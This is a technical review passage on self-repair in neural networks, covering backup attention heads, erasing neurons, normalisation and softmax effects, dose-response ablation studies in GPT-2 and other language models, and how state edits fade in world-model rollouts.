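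Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, and several heads can do it. The first head performs the task and writes a signal that it is complete, so the later ones do nothing. Ablating the first head leaves the original signal in place, so a later head performs the task.

Some evidence supports this hypothesis. The backup heads move names in the intact model on some ordinary text, and they also begin to do so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if the output signalled that the task was already done. However, they saw no sign of repair for some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token. The hypothesis may therefore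 apply only to tasks that several layers can perform.

### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda found partial, noisy repair on general text in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, mostly in the later layers. They used a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, for the Pythia and GPT-2 models, and fewer for the others. Because a head tends to contribute much on only a few tokens, they averaged each head's repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

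### Neurons that erase

Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons behind the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found in whole MLPs. They use the term anti-erasure for the drop in erasure that follows an ablation. Erasure can be partial. If a component $P$ adds $x$ to a logit and a later component $N$ responds by adding $-0.7x$, ablating $P$ also removes $N$'s response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and self-repair is $0.7x$. This requires $N$ to respond to $P$. If some earlier component caused both contributions, ablating $P$ would leave $N$'s in place and the logit would fall by the full $x$.

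Researchers ablated an attention head just before the final MLP in Pythia-160M and took the 2% of tokens where that MLP repaired most. For each token, they picked the neuron that repaired most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. Measuring only the whole MLP would have hidden this erasure, because its total effect nearly always raised the logit on these tokens.

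A few neurons can do much of the repair. Each MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the top one compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Picking the largest of 11,008 changes after the fact favours large values, so this figure should be read with caution. The top neurons' combined repair can also exceed the whole layer's, because other neurons have the opposite effect. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons barely react, while many of the other 40% change slightly in ways that partly cancel out.

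The neurons that do the repair also differ from one prompt to another. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A researcher therefore can't prevent the repair by ablating one fixed set of neurons along with the head. Anti-erasure also doesn't explain all of the repair by MLPs. In Llama-7B, typically only the top repairing neuron had a negative contribution before the ablation, so the others must have helped in some other way.

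MLPs also account for most of the reversal that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent layers in unedited models. To see what drives it, they varied how much of a layer's output the next layer received, from none to twice the normal amount. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially in the early layers. This looks more like replacement than release, since with release alone the next layer would only have stopped opposing. They caution that such an extreme edit takes the model off-distribution and that a separate mechanism may be involved.

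The effect of an edit also depends on its direction. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer by a linear map and found directions in which it only rescales a small addition $v$. After the layer adds its output, the stream contains $(1+\lambda)v$, where $\lambda$ depends on the direction. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the values of $\lambda$ for the earlier layer's strongest directions clustered near $-1$ and $0.5$. At $-1$ the next layer cancels the addition, and at $0.5$ it enlarges the addition by half. Two edits of the same size to the same activation could therefore have very different effects one layer later.

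### Normalisation

Rushing and Nanda expected attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all self-repair, but they also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. The attention and MLP of each Pythia layer run in parallel on the same input, so no attention head or MLP comes after these heads, only the final normalisation.

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the number that normalisation divides it by (called $\sigma$ earlier), and $L$ the output direction of the correct token, so that $\text{logit} = r \cdot L / S$. (GPT-2 and Pythia also subtract the stream's mean before dividing, but this is a linear step that the weights can absorb.) An ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$ and the divisor to $S'$. With the original divisor, the change in the head's direct effect is $\Delta \mathrm{DE} = \Delta H \cdot L / S$. The new logit is

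$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}),$$

and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose that the logit is 15, that the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and that the divisor shrinks slightly, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21 .$$

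The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29 even though no component responded. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the drop because it rescales the whole remaining logit, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

Normalisation rescales every other token's logit too. If a competing token has a logit of 13 and the head did not affect it, that logit rises to 13.26. The gap between the two tokens was 2 and is now $14.79 - 13.26 = 1.53$. Without normalisation it would have shrunk by 0.5, and with normalisation it shrinks by 0.47, so only 0.03 has been repaired. Normalisation therefore looks much more important when a researcher measures the correct token's logit than when they measure its lead over a close competitor.

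### Why the kind of ablation matters

Normalisation repairs a positive logit only if the ablation shrinks the stream. Write the stream as $r = q + h$, where $h$ is the head's output and $q$ is everything else, and let $h'$ be the replacement. The squared length changes from

$$|q|^2 + |h|^2 + 2\,q\cdot h \qquad\text{to}\qquad |q|^2 + |h'|^2 + 2\,q\cdot h' .$$

Zero ablation removes both terms in $h'$, so the stream shrinks unless $h$ pointed strongly against the rest. With resample ablation, $h'$ is typically about as long as $h$, so the stream shrinks mainly because $h$ was aligned with $q$ and $h'$ is less so. Mean ablation lies in between, because averaging cancels the parts that vary and leaves a shorter vector.

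Measurements on one head in Pythia-160M follow this order. Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it shows the effect well, and they again used the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts.

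Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation. They suspect that other apparent cases of self-repair may also be side effects of pushing a model off-distribution.

### How much repair comes from normalisation

To estimate how much normalisation contributes to self-repair across models, Rushing and Nanda took each head's total self-repair and subtracted the changes in what later heads and MLPs contributed. They then divided the remainder by the head's direct effect on each token. This ratio becomes extreme when the direct effect is small, so they limited it to between 0 and 100%. The limited ratio averaged around 30% in many layers.

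The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda also describe it as a share of self-repair. If a head contributed 1 logit and the network restored 0.5, of which normalisation supplied 0.3, normalisation would account for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the repair. The cap also obscures how the repair is distributed across tokens. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that an average of 30% could partly mean that normalisation restores more than the head's entire contribution on 30% of tokens.

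The choice of tokens probably raises the estimate as well. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components tend to support it too, so the head's output aligns with the rest of the stream and removing that output shrinks the stream more. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise measurement. A later estimate, discussed in the next section, is only 4.5%.

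Normalisation explains little of the backup heads' response in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held all the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model, removing the name movers still produced about 80% of the usual growth in the documented backups' importance.

### Redistribution inside attention

The softmax inside an attention head can offset a loss in a similar way. For each earlier position $j$, the head computes a score $a_j$, converts the scores to weights $s_j = e^{a_j}/\sum_k e^{a_k}$, and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_j s_j V_j$, where $V_j$ is the information it copies from position $j$. The weights add up to 1, so removing one position increases the weights of the others.

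Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with three positions. The weights are $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and the values are $[1, 1, 0]$, so the output is 1. Removing the first position's score changes the weights to $[0, 1, 0]$, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second position's score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0. Ablating the first two positions one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

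The repair is usually partial when other positions carry some weight. With weights of $[0.45, 0.45, 0.1]$ and the same values, the output is 0.9. Removing the first position raises the second's weight to $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$, so the output falls by only 0.08. Removing both lowers it by 0.9, more than five times the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

The same redistribution misleads methods that estimate importance from gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change in each activation. Let $z$ be an output logit and $g_j = \partial z/\partial s_j$ its sensitivity to weight $j$. Edin and colleagues show that its sensitivity to the score is

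$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If the positions with substantial weight all carry the same information, then $g_j - g_k$ is close to zero for each pair of them. The remaining positions may differ a lot, but their weights $s_k$ are tiny. The sum is therefore close to zero, even when $g_j$ is large. Raising one position's score increases its weight and takes the same amount of weight from positions that were just as useful.

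This can also hide components in earlier layers. Suppose a text mentions Mary twice and a head attends equally to both mentions. If we ablated an earlier component that makes the first mention easy to find, the head would shift its attention to the second, and the component would seem unimportant.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They considered the most influential 1% of attention weights and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal sensitivities. Every input contained such cases, with averages between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. But the counts depend on the chosen thresholds and don't show how much of a model's total self-repair comes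 from softmax.

Edin and colleagues correct for redistribution by computing the gradient as if the softmax had spread its weight more evenly. This brings in positions with different information, so the differences $g_j - g_k$ no longer all vanish. Their full method, GIM, also treats the normalisation divisor as a constant and halves gradients that count the same input twice. On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM had the highest average score on one of the two measures and scored about the same as the best existing method on the other.

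They also dropped each correction in turn on a related task, rating how much each input token matters to a prediction. Ratings score well if removing the top-rated tokens changes the prediction a lot. For Llama-3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the normalisation correction, but only to 0.68 without the softmax correction. Results were similar for most of the models and datasets they tried. Softmax redistribution is common, but ignoring it seems to distort these estimates much less than ignoring normalisation does.

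## Recruited backup or standing opposition

When a later component contributes more after an ablation, the ablation may have activated it as a backup, or may have removed something it was already counteracting. An ordinary ablation experiment compares only two states, intact and ablated, and both explanations can fit any two measurements. To tell them apart, researchers can weaken the earlier component gradually and measure the later one at each step.

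### What each account predicts

The recruitment account has three premises:

1. In the intact network the backup contributes little, because an earlier component already does the job.
2. Removing the earlier component sets the backup to work.
3. The backup's extra contribution is therefore something that the network does only when damaged.

If the backup works like a switch, as in the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, its contribution stays constant until the earlier component weakens past some threshold.

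The standing-opposition account starts from different premises:

1. In the intact network the later component already responds to the earlier one's signal and pushes the output the other way.
2. The weights determine how hard it pushes per unit of signal, and an edit to an activation leaves the weights alone.
3. Removing the signal therefore removes the push, and the network does nothing that it wasn't doing before.

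This predicts a straight line, with the same slope near the intact state as far from it.

A threshold would be good evidence for recruitment. A straight line is weaker evidence for opposition, because a graded backup produces one too. Suppose that a network's output is

$$y = p + b\,(1-p),$$

and that $p$ and $b$ both equal 1 when nothing is damaged. Setting either one to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, and setting both to 0 makes it 0, so $b$ is a backup for $p$ in any ordinary sense. Yet $b$ contributes $b(1-p)$, which is zero in the intact network and rises in a straight line as $p$ falls.

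### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues built their scale of doses on a true-or-false task. They gave statements to four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and measured the gap between the average logit of the right answer words and that of the wrong ones. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. They kept the pairs that a model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

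In each model, one or two neurons carry much of the verdict. Replacing their activations with the partner statement's values cut the total margin by 53 to 57%. For such a core neuron, let $a(x)$ be the activation on a statement and $a(x')$ the activation on its partner. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

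At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At $0$ its value is halfway between that and its partner's, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At $-1$ it has its partner's value, which reverses its signal.

Any ablation that sets the neuron to a value $v$ corresponds to a dose, $\lambda(v) = 2(m-v)/\Delta$. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to the average, 2, gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $-2$ on the true statement, twice as far from neutral as a full reversal. On the false statement it gives $+2$, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to delete.

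Mean ablation has a related problem. Its dose can become large when a pair's two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the dose reached an absolute value of 5.1. Resample ablation from a balanced pool of statements gives doses of roughly $+1$ and $-1$ about equally often. Some of the prompt-to-prompt noise in earlier studies of self-repair may therefore be variation in dose.

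### A nearly straight response

With the core held at a dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what each later "direction" contributes. A direction here is a single neuron, one output channel of an attention head, or a singular vector of a component's weights. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had set to the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. They propose that this contribution follows

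$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

The "own" term is what the direction contributes when the core carries no verdict, using information that arrives by other routes. The slope $\gamma$ is the direction's coupling to the core. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, and those with a positive slope are "relays", which pass on the core's signal.

If own $= 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the direction contributes $1 - 2 = -1$ in the intact model, $+1$ at dose 0 and $1 + 2 = +3$ at dose $-1$. Someone who saw only the intact model and dose 0 would conclude that the direction had switched from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, although the same rule holds throughout. At dose $-1$ the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so the counterweight's $+3$ opposes that push rather than replacing a missing signal.

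One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 behaves much like this. In the intact model, it lowered the margin by 1.42 on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. At dose $-1$, it raised the margin by 0.47 on true statements and 0.61 on false ones.

Of the 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the straight-line law, but they tested only the slope, and a switch would also pass that test. Of the other 13 directions, seven had no detectable slope and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

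The better evidence for straightness comes from doses left out of the fit. Lines fitted at doses of $+1$, $0$ and $-1$ explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in later runs at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The median error was 9% of a direction's range.

When they instead withheld dose 0 and fitted the other four doses, the median error at dose 0 was again 9%. If a component had stayed at rest until dose 0 and then risen steadily, the error would have been about 38%. So the typical direction does not have a threshold at the midpoint, although the median does not rule out exceptions or gentler bends.

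The response is only roughly linear. At the half doses, a parabola through the three fitted points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter. Both alternatives treated true and false statements separately, while the line used one slope for both, which may explain some of their advantage. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves. They claim the law only for $|\lambda| \le 1$, because the response usually flattens beyond full reversal. Only ten of the 68 directions kept following their lines past that point.

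If the slope is a property of the trained network and not of the experiment, it should be at least partly predictable from the weights. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how well its input weights align with what the core writes, compared with random components in the same layer. Within each model, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of $\gamma$ was between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict the sign of $\gamma$, so it can't identify counterweights in advance. It also correlated about equally well with the direction's contribution in the intact model, so it may reflect general importance to the task as much as the slope.

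They had chosen directions whose weights strongly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Such directions are especially likely to oppose a truth signal, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are elsewhere in these models. Nearly all the evidence also comes from one task with a one-word answer.

### The dose test on GPT-2 small

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small is a fairer test because Wang and colleagues had already labelled its heads. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the three name movers as the core and ran 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names swap places. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven had reliable slopes and nearly linear responses, and all seven slopes were negative. These seven were five backup heads, the third name mover, and the copy-suppression head, 10.7.

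Head 10.7 had a slope of $-0.89$, and the next steepest was $-0.13$. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The response of the remaining head, the second negative name mover, fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that head 10.7 was interfering, so they also held it at its partner value. A line then explained 97% of the variance in the response, up from 41%.

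The weights suggest a mechanism here too. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope correlated at 0.82 with the alignment between the name movers' output and the weights that determine what a later head looks for. There was no such correlation for the weights that determine which positions attract attention or for those that determine what a head copies from them. This fits the earlier finding that removing the name movers changes where the later heads attend.

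The results depend heavily on the measurement in the intact model. Without it, two of the later heads no longer have reliable slopes, and a head in layer 8 gains one even though edits in layer 9 cannot affect it. The experiment could not test two of the backups because they are in the same layer as the core.

### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

Gong and colleagues approached the same circuit from the recruitment side. Their ranking of possible backups comes from a method called conditional co-ablation. Given a primary set $S$, here the three name movers, it scores every other head $u$ by how much more its ablation matters once $S$ is gone:

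$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared size of a change in logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. The method needs no labels or gradients.

The invented network above shows why the subtraction helps. In the intact state, neither ablating $b$ nor nudging it changes anything, because the factor $1 - p$ is zero, so measuring $b$ alone can't distinguish it from a component that does nothing. Once $p$ is removed, ablating $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any score that uses only a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model.

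They judged each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that it places a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing scores 0.5.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

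Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states, since the method still scored 0.905 with plain squared distances instead of weighted ones. But only eight of the 141 candidates are documented backups, so a method can score high and still rank many false alarms near the top. Only four of the top ten heads were documented backups. With the name movers removed, ablating those four lowered the margin by 0.21 on average. Ablating the other six raised it by 0.12, so those six are not all backups that Wang and colleagues overlooked.

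In Gong and colleagues' freezing test, holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model removed 55% of the repair, while holding a matched random set as a control removed none. The model's ability to choose the right name also depends on the backups. With only the name movers removed, GPT-2 small still chose correctly 97% of the time. Also removing the top-ranked heads lowered this to 70%, compared with 72% for removing the documented backups instead and 81% for removing random heads.

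### Whether the two papers conflict

Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe backup behaviour as the release of a coupling already active in the intact model. Their measurements differ much less than their descriptions do. The backup heads already add to the margin before any ablation, and their effect grew at each step as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers.

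"Opposition" doesn't describe them well either, because their direct contributions favour the right name even in the intact model. Their negative slope means only that they favour it more when the name movers favour it less. Judging by the fitted values, about ten of the 52 counterweights on the true-or-false task are similar. For example, one neuron in Mistral's layer 24 has own $= 0.095$ and $\gamma = -0.093$, so it contributes 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 at dose 0 and 0.188 at dose $-1$. This is almost exactly the graded backup of the invented example.

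Part of the disagreement is over what "dormant" means. A component can contribute nothing in the intact network and still respond slightly when the component it backs up is slightly weakened. A true switch would also contribute nothing in the intact network, but it would not respond to a slight weakening. Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out such switches in other settings.

The two methods also favour different components. Suppose that a component's effect can be summarised by its contribution to one margin, and that removing the primary set amounts to dose 0. Conditional co-ablation then gives a score of $\text{own}^2 - (\text{own}+\gamma)^2$. The values below are invented:

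| | own | γ | Intact | Dose 0 | Co-ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded backup | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Opponent that becomes a helper | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pure eraser | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

All three raise the margin by 2 when the primary set is removed, and they have the same slope. Conditional co-ablation would still rank the graded backup first and the eraser last, because it ranks components by how much their effects grow in size. It is designed to find backups and will miss much of the repair that comes from reduced suppression. The dose test classifies all three as counterweights, which hides a difference in what they do on ordinary inputs.

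Estimates of how much the negative heads contribute still disagree. Judging by the slopes, head 10.7 supplies about 70% of the compensation on this circuit. McDougall and colleagues attributed only 39% to the two negative heads together, and Gong and colleagues measured a direct gain of 1.11 from the backups, which is also hard to reconcile with a minor role for them. But the slopes measure total effects, so later suppression may already have cancelled part of what a backup added. They also come from weakening two name movers, whereas the other figures come from removing all three. A dose experiment on all three that recorded direct contributions would be a more useful comparison.

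### Reconciling 30% and 4.5% for normalisation

The two estimates of how much compensation comes from normalisation are percentages of different quantities. Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in one compensating direction.

The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen. Between the intact model and the most extreme dose, $\lambda = -7$, its contribution on true statements rose by 6.94, from $-2.86$ to about $+4.08$. The normalisation divisor also grew, which alone would shrink any fixed contribution to 0.89 of its size. Shrinking $-2.86$ by that factor gives a rise of 0.31, or 4.5% of the total. In half of the cases that Ahmad and colleagues tabulate, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. Normalisation also cannot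 explain the crossings, because rescaling by a positive factor cannot make a negative contribution positive.

The edits differ too. Deletion tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, but a dose replaces the core's activation with another value, and an extreme dose writes more to the stream than the intact core did. Ahmad and colleagues state that their figure does not apply to ablation by deletion.

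Measuring a margin instead of a single logit also makes the effect of normalisation look smaller. A rough calculation converts their data to the earlier measure. At dose $-1$, Llama's margin on true statements was 1.44, which would have been 1.41 without the 2.3% increase from the change in the divisor. The dose had reduced the margin by at least 2.1 logits, so normalisation restored between 1 and 2% of the loss.

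Both estimates can be right, because normalisation matters when a researcher deletes a head and reads a single logit, but matters little when they swap an activation and read a margin.

### Where compensation might come from

Networks can keep working after ablations that never happen in ordinary use. This is less puzzling if the compensating components already do something useful in the intact network, because training need not have rewarded the ability to withstand ablation. The question is then why later layers respond in the opposite direction to earlier ones.

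McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that a natural form of dropout occurs during training. This conjecture is needed only if self-repair developed because it made the network robust. It would be most convincing for backup components with no ordinary function, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small move names on other text.

Superposition is another possible explanation. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features overlapping directions, so writing one feature also disturbs others. Later layers might learn to cancel the disturbance, and removing its source would then remove the need for cancellation. This could explain erasure, but it explains less well why a head starts to copy the right name. Gupta and colleagues' result that the smallest Pythia model compensated most would make sense if narrower models have more interference, though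 models of different sizes differ in many other ways. None of the ablation experiments described here varied the amount of superposition, so this explanation is still a guess.

The iterative inference hypothesis has more support. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds a draft answer and that many layers reduce its remaining error. In a simple version, earlier layers have written $x$ towards a target $u$, and a later layer adds $\eta\,(u - x)$ for some fraction $\eta$. The later layer's output is therefore linear in $x$, with slope $-\eta$. It adds nothing when the earlier layers have hit the target, which makes it look like a dormant backup, and it subtracts when they have overshot, which makes it look like an eraser. The hypothesis is attractive given the mixed evidence because one rule produces both kinds of compensation.

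Some heads do respond in proportion. Rushing and Nanda tested a head in GPT-2 medium and found that its direct effect fell further as they fed it more of its own output. But other heads became stronger under the same treatment, which a rule that only corrects errors doesn't predict.

They also observed that induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, did not seem to be repaired, and they counted this against the hypothesis. Gong and colleagues later found that these heads are repaired, at least when they are removed as a group. Ablating the documented induction heads in GPT-2 small lowered the log-probability of the correct continuation by only 0.27. Also ablating the heads that their method identified as compensators lowered it by 8.5, about ten times as much as when random heads were ablated in their place. In the other models they tested, ablating the next-strongest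 induction heads had about as much effect as ablating the ones their method picked, so these circuits probably share the work among similar heads instead of keeping some as backups. A harder objection to answer is that iterative inference explains little about circuits that need specialised heads in a particular order, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that turn attention away from the repeated name.

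Fewer studies examine how compensation develops during training. Ahmad and colleagues found the same kind of response in the base versions of their models, before instruction tuning, so pretraining alone can produce it. In Mistral, the compensating directions restored 24 to 25% of the lost margin in the base model but only 8 to 11% in the tuned one. Rohweder and colleagues' comparison of nested and flat training data suggests that the data also affect compensation. Neither result shows when compensation appears. Repeating the dose experiment on successive checkpoints of one training run could show whether counterweights develop alongside the components they oppose or only after those components are strong enough to overshoot.

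## Correction by the model's own dynamics

In a world model's imagined rollout, the later effect of an edit depends only on the actions and the transition function, which the model applies at every step.

### How an edit shrinks

Let $s_t$ be the model's whole state, which in an RSSM consists of the memory $h_t$ and the latent $z_t$, and let $s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$. Add a small edit $\delta_0$ to one copy of the state, leave another copy alone, and give both the same actions and random draws. The difference between the copies then follows

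$$\delta_{t+1} = F(s_t + \delta_t, a_t) - F(s_t, a_t) \approx J_t\,\delta_t ,$$

where the Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. After $k$ steps the edit has become $J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$, or $J^k\delta_0$ if the Jacobian stays the same. The approximation holds for small edits and smooth functions. DreamerV3's latent is discrete, so a small edit may leave a sampled value unchanged or flip it outright.

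Suppose that the state has two directions, that the transition halves any difference in the first and preserves any difference in the second, and that an edit adds 1 to both:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1.0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^4\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.0625\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After four steps, the edit keeps 6% of its original size in the first direction and all of it in the second. Its overall length has fallen from 1.41 to 1.00, so someone who measured only the length would report that 71% of the edit remains, which is not true in either direction.

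In control theory, a direction is stable if its factor is below 1 in size, unstable if it is above 1, and marginally stable if it is exactly 1. Small differences in the factor matter over a long rollout. After 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of an edit and a factor of 0.99 leaves 61%, while a factor of 1.02 makes the edit 2.7 times as large.

An edit can also leave the directions in which a researcher made it without getting smaller. With

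$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^4\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.0625\end{pmatrix},$$

the edit has almost disappeared from the second direction after four steps, but it is as long as it was at the start. It fades only later.

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) studied a recurrent world model of two colliding objects. They changed an object's velocity by editing the model's 192-dimensional state within a four-dimensional plane, then ran the model for 12 steps without observations. After one step, the original plane contained only 0.8 to 13.7% of the edit's squared length in three trained models, while a random four-dimensional plane would contain about 2%. They also calculated where the plane should have moved, using the product of Jacobians along the unedited run. The moved plane contained 86.9 to 97.4% of the edit's squared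 length after one step and 87.8 to 98.3% after twelve. A researcher who monitored only the original plane would have concluded that the model corrected the edit almost immediately.

These percentages are shares of the difference at each step, so they show where the edit went but not how much of it survived. To test whether the edit still mattered, Chen and Liu restarted the model from the unedited state plus the difference that the Jacobians predicted. This restored much of the edit's effect on later predictions. However, a linear approximation using the derivatives at the unedited state had substantial errors in predicting the full-size edit's effect on future outputs.

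The actions matter too. In a closed-loop rollout the policy $\pi$ chooses actions from the edited state, which adds a term to the Jacobian:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}\right)\delta_t .$$

An edit might tilt a pole balanced on a cart. If the tilt would grow by a factor of 1.1 per step without the policy's response, and that response contributes $-0.3$, the total factor is 0.8 and the tilt fades. The model has simulated a tilted pole and the policy has straightened it, so the model itself has not undone the edit. Repeating the rollout with the actions from the unedited run would show this, because the tilt would then grow.

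### Attractors and slow directions

Research on recurrent networks helps explain why some directions fade and others last. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the network's update $F$ leaves unchanged for some input $x$, so that $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. It is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a numerical method for finding such points, which starts from thousands of states that the network visits in use and minimises the distance between each state and its successor. The search also finds slow points, where the state changes very little from step to step.

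A network that has to remember something needs directions in which changes to its state do not fade. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) examined networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Their approximate fixed points lay along a line, and at each point, changes along the line faded most slowly. The position on the line can therefore store the evidence accumulated so far. An edit that pushes the state off the line should fade, while an edit of the same size along the line should persist and change what the network remembers.

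The linear analysis is least reliable for the edits that last longest. Its usual justification is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites. The theorem guarantees that a network behaves like its linear approximation near a fixed point if the point is hyperbolic, meaning that no direction has a factor of exactly 1 in size. If a direction does have such a factor, the terms that the approximation ignores determine whether an edit in that direction eventually fades.

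An edit's effect should sometimes fade. Friction slows a real ball, so an accurate model should gradually lose an edit that speeds the ball up. In a chaotic system, small differences should grow instead. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) measured one-step Jacobians in networks that imitate physical systems and found that some networks damp small disturbances while others amplify them. Damping can make a model look stable even when it has learned the wrong dynamics. How long an edit should last therefore depends on the environment, and a researcher needs to know this expected duration before calling the edit's disappearance a correction.

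Designers of world models often want disturbances to fade, because errors in the state spread the same way edits do. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) bounds how far a rollout diverges after an error in its initial latent, based on the size of the error, the norms of the Jacobians and the length of the rollout. It proposes penalising large Jacobians during training. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) limits the largest factor in the linear core of its latent dynamics through its architecture. If that limit is below 1, any edit to the linear core must eventually fade unless the rest of the model feeds it back.

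### Three ways for an edit to disappear

Suppose a world model simulates a red ball rolling to the right, and a researcher edits the model's state so that the ball rolls upwards. Ten steps later, the ball no longer rolls upwards. It may be back on its original path, in which case the edited and unedited runs have merged and the edit has no further effect. Or it may be following another path that was common in training, such as rolling along a wall. In that case, the runs have not merged, and the edit still affects what happens next, though not as the researcher intended.

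An edit can also change something that the model never carries forward, which corresponds to a factor of zero in the linear picture. If the researcher turns the ball blue, the decoder may draw a blue ball for one frame. But if the transition function does not use colour, the next frame will show whatever colour the model produces by default.

The distance between the edited and unedited states shows whether the edited state has returned to the original path or moved to another familiar one. But the two states also become identical when the transition does not use the edited detail, so distance alone cannot show whether the model tracks that detail. Testing this requires a control in which the model observes a blue ball and then imagines the following steps. If the blue fades there too, the model had no lasting memory of colour for the edit to change.

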